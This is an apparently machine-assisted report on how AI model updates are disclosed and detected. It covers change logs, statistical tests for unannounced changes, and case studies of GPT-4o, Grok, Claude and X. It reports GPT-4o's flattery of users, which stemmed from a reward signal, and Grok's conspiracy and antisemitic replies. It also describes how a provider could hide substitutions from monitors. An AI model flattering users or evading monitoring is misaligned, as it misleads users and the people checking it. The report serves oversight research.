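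The researchers judged whether an update "could raise" risk by its type. They sorted the entries into eight types and matched each type to the sources of systemic risk listed in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for developers. New features, greater capabilities and wider availability all counted as changes that could raise risk. The researchers did not test whether a particular update had made a model more dangerous.

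This method produces a broad category. The researchers think a full risk assessment should follow updates such as the addition of web search to Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. An iPhone app exposes more people to any fault in a model, but it doesn't give the model new abilities. The 61.1% is best read as the share of updates that might deserve a closer look. The researchers did find that updates changed what models could do. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases.

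Neither headline percentage corresponds to a whole number of entries out of 143, so the researchers probably calculated them from a different total. One entry can describe several updates, which might explain the discrepancy.

The low figure for safety is also hard to interpret. Developers may have made few safety updates, or they may have made many without listing them, in which case the sample would miss them. The second explanation is plausible because only two of the nine providers in the Scorecard flag safety-relevant changes. A company might also prefer not to tell attackers which weakness it has just fixed.

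System cards and other model documents have a similar problem. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), another project that scores them, reports that their versioning is ad hoc or absent and that they often stay the same while the models change.

### A version without its own system card

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a slower, more expensive version called GPT-5.4 Pro. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published that day, covers only the first. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author wrote that Pro was probably the best model in the world for some potentially dangerous work, such as biological research, and objected that OpenAI had published no safety tests of it.

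They had noticed the gap by accident. They spent $6,000 running a biology test on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the scores were noticeably higher. They then looked for OpenAI's safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro and found that it had no system card either.

Readers replied that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computing power, not a separate model. It seemed to make several attempts at a problem in parallel and choose the best. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it had already referred people to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 card, it called the Thinking results "strong proxies" for the Pro version. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post and apologised for not searching harder.

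They still recommended that independent teams test such versions, and OpenAI's own practice was a good argument for doing so. OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology, because the extra computing power could raise its scores and the Thinking model was already close to the company's threshold for high risk. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

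The disagreement is partly about what a system card should cover. If the weights are what matters, one card is enough for both versions. But users get a whole system, and here a change in how OpenAI ran the model seems to have made it more capable without new training. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had made this point about o3-pro, arguing that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters, and that a company that skips some tests should say so openly.

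OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, says that the company generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and that it tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter. Readers therefore know that OpenAI chose which tests to repeat, though they still have to accept its judgement.

The same card compares GPT-5.5 with four earlier models. OpenAI notes that the earlier models' scores come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The label gpt-5.4-thinking may therefore refer to one version in the March card and another in the April card. If the two cards give different scores, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the test results varied by chance. OpenAI also recalculated the older models' scores on a health test after revising the test,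 which makes comparisons within the new card fairer but comparisons with older cards harder.

Critics sometimes say that a company has published too little to compare. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that after SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in summer 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency documents.

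### Whether the disclosures are true or useful

In these studies, a company earns a point by publishing information that meets a criterion. IBM earned one for disclosing that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. The raters could see that IBM had given a figure but had no practical way to check it. Wan and colleagues note that this cost is very difficult for outsiders to estimate.

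Safety results are no easier to check. On one test in the GPT-5.5 card, the score for hateful content fell from 0.943 (1 is best) for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. That may well be right, but a reader would need the test conversations to confirm it. A provider gets the same credit on the Scorecard's question about numerical safety results whether or not its explanation is correct.

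A missing point is even weaker evidence. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct, and a provider with a low score could still keep excellent internal records of every snapshot it has tested. The scores also depend on how willing a company is to answer questions. Earlier research had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about their commitment to protect their models' weights from theft. The index found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, partly because some of them published new information in response to it. These disclosures benefited the public, but they don't show that the weights became any safer.

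None of these studies measured whether customers or regulators read the documents or did anything differently as a result. A hospital that never opens its provider's change log is no better prepared for an update than one whose provider doesn't keep a log. If a log has no entry for a particular week, researchers who study only the documents can conclude at most that the provider announced nothing. Someone has to query the model before and after that week to find out whether its behaviour changed.

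## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

An outsider can look for unannounced changes by sending a service the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), using the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and mostly just answered "No". GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

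Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model had changed how it guessed rather than lost an ability. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when a model listed the divisors it needed to check, it usually didn't check them.

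Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that called every number composite would get about the June score on an evenly mixed test. The March score is well above guessing, which doesn't quite fit Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But they had left out composites with factors below 30, so their numbers were probably harder to classify.

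A model's behavior can matter as much as its abilities. In the original study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer could quickly delete the marks, but a company's product that ran the answers automatically would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point and add that users who have worked out how to prompt a model may have to start again after an update.

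OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so these researchers already knew the model had changed. When a provider announces nothing, a tester also has to distinguish a real change from the ordinary variation in a chatbot's answers.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same source. It has five steps:

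1. The tester chooses a reference. For an open model such as Meta's Llama, this can be a copy running on the tester's own computer. For a closed model, it has to be answers that the tester saved from the same service earlier.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and the service, with the same settings. Gao and colleagues typically used 25 scraps of Wikipedia in five languages, asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each side.
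3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It uses these counts to calculate a distance between the two sets.
4. The program pools the answers, shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" at random, and calculates the distance again. It repeats this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.05, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

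The distance, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose two reference answers share 6 tokens on average, two service answers share 8, and a reference answer and a service answer share 5. The distance is 6 + 8 − 2 × 5, or 4. If the reference and the service were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The shuffling shows how far from zero the distance could be by chance.

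In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical real difference about three times in four. The differences came from quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. The test was much weaker at detecting a model stored with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. It could detect fine-tuning on programming examples even with prompts from Wikipedia, which helps a tester who doesn't know what a provider has changed.

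Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models and nine companies. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test, while Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Each test of an endpoint cost at most a dollar.

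A company may fail the test without cheating, because it compressed the model or made a mistake in how each next word is chosen. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter a model's answers.

### Providers that try to avoid detection

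A company can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one a customer paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether customers can catch a provider that tries to hide this.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work. Models can seldom state their own size or whether they have been compressed, and a provider can add a system prompt telling one model to claim to be another. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish original models' text from that of compressed copies, but these were right about half the time, no better than chance. Compression barely changed scores on standard tests. On one large set of exam questions, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%.

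Model Equality Testing also did badly in this setting. On the smaller models it detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time. The original paper reported 77.4%, but that was a median over several alterations, some of them cruder. On larger models the test worked better until the provider mixed answers from the compressed and uncompressed models. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

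A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by writing new prompts that resemble ordinary use. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method reliably catches a provider determined to cheat.

Crude substitution is easier to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed significantly from the official models' answers. According to the paper, a service that passes has only matched the official model on the prompts tested. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, and tests its method on 16 models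 from ten families.

### Cheaper detectors for continuous monitoring

Even a one-dollar audit becomes expensive when a tester has to repeat it constantly to learn when a service changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes that costs almost nothing. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of the top few candidates for that token. These numbers contain far more information than the token itself. Because they fluctuate slightly between identical requests, the method averages about ten readings for each candidate and compares the averages with earlier ones. It then shuffles the old and new readings together to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

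The method could detect fine-tuning on as little as one example. Its main limit is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them, and a provider can switch them off.

A second paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses carefully chosen prompts instead of log probabilities. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, so the model should always pick the most likely token. But on some prompts, which they call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding differences decide which one the model picks. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches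 zero, the signal from a small change vanishes on an ordinary prompt but grows without limit on a border input.

To find border inputs, a program sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It samples each of five such prompts 50 times as a reference, and later checks each with three new requests. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would get identical answers by chance only about once in a thousand checks ((1/4)^5 = 1/1,024).

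The costs below are for checking one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The detection score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered copy, so guessing scores 0.5. The last row comes from the later paper, which used more models, so small differences in score mean little.

| Method | What the service must return | Cost per year | Detection score |
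|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |

Model Equality Testing looks poor here partly because many of the changes were tiny. In the later paper, a version run at temperature zero reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

Both methods have found changes in live services. Using log probabilities, the researchers watched 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Endpoints run by the hosting company Fireworks changed at a rate of about 2.2 times a year each, and those run by Chutes about 0.8. With border inputs, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. These were mostly cheap models, so the rate may differ for the leading companies' main products.

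At least one of the eight changes was disclosed. Together AI's change log shows that on 29 January it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The detector caught the switch, but testers could learn the cause only from the log. Outside monitoring and change logs therefore work best together, because a tester can look for detected changes that have no matching log entry.

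### How many prompts a test needs

These detectors show that something changed. To find out whether a particular behaviour became more common, a tester has to count it. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and a tester wants to know whether an update has raised this to 4%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

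Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With 0.02 and 0.04, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0384, or 0.058, and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the test needs about 1,140 prompts for each version. A tester who sent 100 prompts to each would expect two refusals from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

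Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 0.02% to 0.04% takes about 118,000 prompts per version. A tester needs about 30,000 answers just to have a 95% chance of seeing one example of something that happens once in 10,000 answers. A service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce 10,000 such answers in that time, so users can encounter a problem long before any outside tester does.

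Testers need fewer questions if they know which subject to test. A few dozen questions about drug interactions would reveal the loss in the invented update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) recommend that companies building on someone else's model write down how it must behave, group their tests by type of risk, and refuse any update that fails a group. In an exploratory trial on several model versions, targeted tests found faults that overall scores had missed. But a company can refuse an update only if the provider still offers the old version.

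Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Someone who checks an unchanged service every hour at the 5% significance level should expect about 438 a year. The study of border inputs dealt with this by counting a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more.

### What a detected change doesn't reveal

A statistical alarm doesn't show which part of the system changed. New weights, a new system prompt, compression and a move to different chips can all shift the answers, and log-probability tracking doesn't distinguish between them. An outsider can sometimes narrow the possibilities. If several companies host the same open model and only one company's endpoint changes, the cause is probably at that company. With a closed model, the outsider may have no other endpoint to compare.

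The provider's motive is even harder to infer, because the same shift could come from a cost cut, a safety fix or a mistake. TAIRC advises organisations to report only the difference they observed on particular dates, and not to attribute it to a model update unless they have evidence of one.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart only because they got the problems wrong in different ways. A change of chips might set off a very sensitive detector without affecting any user.

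The opposite error, missing a change that matters, is more worrying. A provider could loosen the classifier that blocks questions about weapons without changing the model's reply to the letter "x", so a monitor based on such prompts would report no change. These detectors also query the API, while most people use a chatbot app, which may run a different snapshot with different instructions. It would be sensible to run a cheap detector all the time, regularly test the behaviours that matter most, and, when an alarm goes off, use agents that describe in words what differs.

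### Content hashes and hardware attestation

Statistical tests can only give probabilistic evidence that two models are the same. A content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, gives a definite answer about files, because changing even one weight produces a different code. Replicate labels its models with these codes and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall note that a tester who records the code can later check that the host is serving an identical copy, and they found no other provider or host that offers this.

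A hash has limits even when the host is honest. It covers only the files used to compute it, so a separate safety filter could change without affecting the hash. It also doesn't show how large a change is, since a trivial edit and a complete replacement both produce an unrelated hash. A dishonest host can display the right hash while running something else.

Hardware attestation addresses that last problem. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the computer's operator can't secretly alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights running there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with one the developer has published. If a system card included the same hash, outsiders would have most of the missing chain of custody.

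The technique slows a service only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on an Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of about 3%. With a single request it fell by 15%, but commercial services handle many requests at once. The experiment used a small model on one chip, so it doesn't show how much the technique would slow a large model spread over many chips.

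Adoption is a bigger obstacle to attestation than speed. Providers have to choose to offer it, and customers need to know what the signed software does, so in practice much of it must be open for inspection. Customers also have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid relying on a manufacturer, but they are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

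Attestation, like the cryptographic commitments described earlier, could show that a model had changed but not how, so customers would still have to test it.

### Contracts that discourage testing

Outside testers may also be breaking a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that may restrict benchmarking, though only Cohere prohibits it explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which they might apply to a benchmark. Researchers have tested several of these companies' models anyway, but a cautious university lawyer might advise against it.

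The wording of the broader clauses suggests they are meant to stop rivals from using a service to build competing products. That is a reasonable aim, but a test that helps a rival can also serve the public. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Providers also have a practical reason to be wary of safety testing, because someone who sends a thousand requests for dangerous information to measure refusals looks much like someone who wants the information.

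Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect people who benchmark a service in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim, and notify the provider within a set period. Copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law already contain similar protections.

The details would affect how useful the rule is. Testers should give notice after a test, because a dishonest provider who was warned in advance could send their requests to the genuine model. A strict ban on commercial aims might exclude companies that monitor services for paying customers, and those companies may be the most able to afford continuous testing. A safe harbour would remove a legal risk, but it would not oblige a provider to return log probabilities or keep an old snapshot available for comparison.

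## Case reports from ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and the X feed

Outside tests can show that a service has changed, but usually only the company that runs it can explain why. Changes to four products are unusually well documented in public. OpenAI retrained the model behind ChatGPT. Someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the written instructions for the chatbot Grok. Anthropic introduced faults into the software that runs Claude. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, replaced the hand-written ranking rules for its feed with a trained model.

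These cases are not a representative sample. Users complained loudly about the first three, and X chose to publish its code. Readers can't estimate from these cases how often updates go wrong, because they exclude faults that no one noticed. The main accounts also come from the companies, which decide what to include. The products differ in so many ways that readers can't attribute a difference between two cases to the kind of change alone. But the cases do show that particular safeguards can fail, and how they failed.

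### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

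An invented example shows how a new signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, and training then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI's post does not give the real proportions.

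OpenAI's update generally scored well on the standard question sets, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the test results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

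The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to score well on such a test.

Users noticed the flattery within days and shared screenshots, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday OpenAI had also concluded from its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the old model on Monday.

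OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more guardrails. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the much longer one published on 2 May. He compared it to a good report on a service outage, and was struck that the fault this time was in a personality.

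Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could confirm the flattery, but outsiders could not confirm its cause without retraining the model or at least having both sets of weights for model diffing. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company said only that each "may have played a part".

OpenAI then announced new rules for releases:

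- Problems with hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results are good.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and volunteers sometimes try a model before its release.
- OpenAI announces updates to ChatGPT's models even when they seem subtle, and explains their known limitations.

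Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept the first rule, because a blocked launch leaves no public trace unless OpenAI chooses to report it. The last rule is easier to check, and the record is mixed. OpenAI's change-log entries for chat-latest in June and August 2026 contained no such explanation, but they were written for API customers, while the promise concerned ChatGPT, which has separate release notes. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI does not disclose which snapshot ChatGPT is using, so a user who reads an announcement still can't tie it to a fixed version of the model.

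### Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to people on X. For a few hours the bot kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about South Africa, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. The new instruction "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

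X users noticed the replies immediately, and CNBC reproduced them. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the theory, and it answered no. Elsewhere, Grok wrote that its prompt included an instruction to treat the theory as real. Both answers are weak evidence because they are a chatbot's account of its own instructions.

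xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process for prompts, Neowin (2025) reports. It did not name the person or reveal the exact wording. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. This time the company promised stricter checks on who could edit the prompt. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and track every change to it, and invited the public to comment on alterations.

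xAI published Grok's prompt too late to help anyone find the line responsible for the May incident. A better test came in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. By then the public prompt included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed the line, but outsiders could still see it because GitHub keeps earlier versions.

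The line they found was a plausible cause, but in a fuller explanation a few days later, xAI mainly blamed a code update that had been live for about 16 hours. The update had given Grok other instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people, and had made it more likely to echo extremist posts in the conversations it was replying to. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by testing which instructions produced the bad replies.

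A published prompt is therefore useful to reviewers only if it contains every instruction the bot receives and the live bot is using it. A GitHub page can't prove either. Even so, outsiders had more information than in the GPT-4o case. They could narrow the possible causes to a few sentences, and xAI could test each sentence by deleting it, whereas OpenAI would have had to retrain its model to test its theory.

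The stricter checks that xAI promised in May were meant to stop employees from bypassing review. They might not stop a harmful change the company had approved, and xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised.

### Faults in the software that serves Claude

Anthropic has published two reports explaining why Claude's answers got worse during certain periods. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. None of the six changes described in these reports involved new training, and the affected models kept their names throughout.

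| Began | Fixed or reversed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| 25 August 2025 | 2 September | A misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code |
| 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | New code exposed a fault that sometimes discarded the most likely next token |
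| 4 March 2026 | 7 April | The default reasoning effort in Claude Code fell from high to medium |
| 26 March 2026 | 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning |
| 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers |

The third fault shows how hard it can be to review even ordinary code. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, and in August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a second fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens occasionally returned completely wrong ones, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

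Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints and did not open an investigation until late that month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

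In early September, Anthropic posted a notice, which Willison reproduced, saying that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records further updates on 12 September and the full report on 17 September. According to the full report, the routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some people were affected much more than others.

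Outsiders could see that some answers were bad, but they were unlikely to find the cause. In early August, fewer than one in 100 separate requests would have been misrouted on average. The second and third faults did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms, so a customer could in principle have compared the same model across hosts and concluded that the problem was at Anthropic. Pinning a snapshot did not protect customers, because the weights had not changed.

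Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. Six months later users noticed another decline, this time in Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis that appeared to be by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that from late February to early March Claude, which had been reading several files before editing, began editing sooner and needed more correction. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning.

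Both sides were partly right. Anthropic later confirmed in a post-mortem that three changes had made Claude Code worse, including the lower reasoning effort that many users suspected. But only that change took effect during the weeks the analysis covered, and only towards the end, so the post-mortem does not fully explain the decline described in the analysis.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the product for seven weeks before explaining why. The word "silently" is unfair for the first change, because Anthropic had listed the new effort level in its change log and shown users a message about it, though many complained that the change was not announced prominently enough. Anthropic could not announce the deletion bug while it did not know about it. The criticism of the delay is stronger, because Anthropic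 made the first change on 4 March and did not give a full explanation until 23 April.

The bug was in code that people could read, but it got past several human and automated reviews and the usual software tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to save computation, but instead deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Readable code can still be checked again later by a better reviewer. Anthropic afterwards gave the faulty code to two of its own models, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

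The length limit was also a written instruction, but reading it would not have revealed that it hurt performance. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of testing showed no problem. Anthropic found one only when it deleted lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

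All three of the 2026 faults affected Claude Code and related products but not the API, so someone monitoring the API would have missed them. That may also be why the continuous testing Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent them. Anthropic says it will now test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. According to both post-mortems, users' reports helped to find the faults.

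### The code behind the X feed

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published part of the code that chose posts for its "For You" feed. Outsiders quickly found rules they could understand and object to. An analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute described a boost for paying subscribers. A reply that drew an answer from the post's author counted as much as 75 reposts. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a German media institute, says in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier code revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. He says only that these could have influenced what people saw, so the code is better evidence of a boost for subscribers than of a political one.

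Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described Twitter's 2023 code release as heavily redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. Critics quoted by Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’*, objected that readers could not understand the code without the missing data. Twitter did not release the trained models that the feed already used. Musk had promised regular updates, but Social Media Today reports that none followed.

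Musk made a new promise on 10 January 2026. X would publish all the code for recommending posts and advertisements within seven days, then repeat this every four weeks with "comprehensive developer notes", as Jacobs (2026), in *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days*, reported. The code appeared on 20 January. PPC Land (2026) found that X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most other hand-written rules of thumb. A model derived from Grok now looks at what a person has liked, shared and replied to, and predicts how likely they are to take each of 15 actions on a new post. The feed then combines the predictions:

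score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Here a weight is a number that X sets for each action, not one of the numbers inside the model. Likes raise the score and blocks lower it, but X withheld the values of the weights, citing security. It also left out the trained model, its training data and the advertising code that Musk had explicitly promised.

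Several experts concluded that the release revealed less than the one in 2023. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University says outsiders can't use the release for auditing and more of the decisions now happen inside models that even X's engineers don't understand. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, could not reproduce the feed because the release included the code to run the model but not the model itself. Wiedemann argues that X no longer needs a written rule to favour certain politics, because a model trained to predict reactions can learn that angry posts get them, and populist accounts post more of those. Readers can't confirm or refute that argument from the published code, because any such preference would be in the trained model.

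X did not keep to the four-week schedule at first. Bessi (2026) had studied the January code, and the next update described in *xAI* came more than sixteen weeks later, on 15 May. It changed 187 files and added over 18,000 lines. In July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares this promise with earlier offers that had fallen short.

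The experts' verdict on the January release needs updating, because X published much more on 13 August. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* says the new code was 10 to 15 times larger and included the filters and the weight of each action. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said people could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. X also began testing a tool that shows people whether their account or posts have labels from X that might limit their reach.

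Since August, outsiders have been able to follow some changes almost as they happen. Peter Mick, who reads each release with Claude's help, reported in December 2026 that the weight for tapping "not interested" had changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72. His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists three values in between. Mick also mentions code changes on 19 and 24 November and another release in December, so by late autumn X seemed to be publishing more often than Musk had promised.

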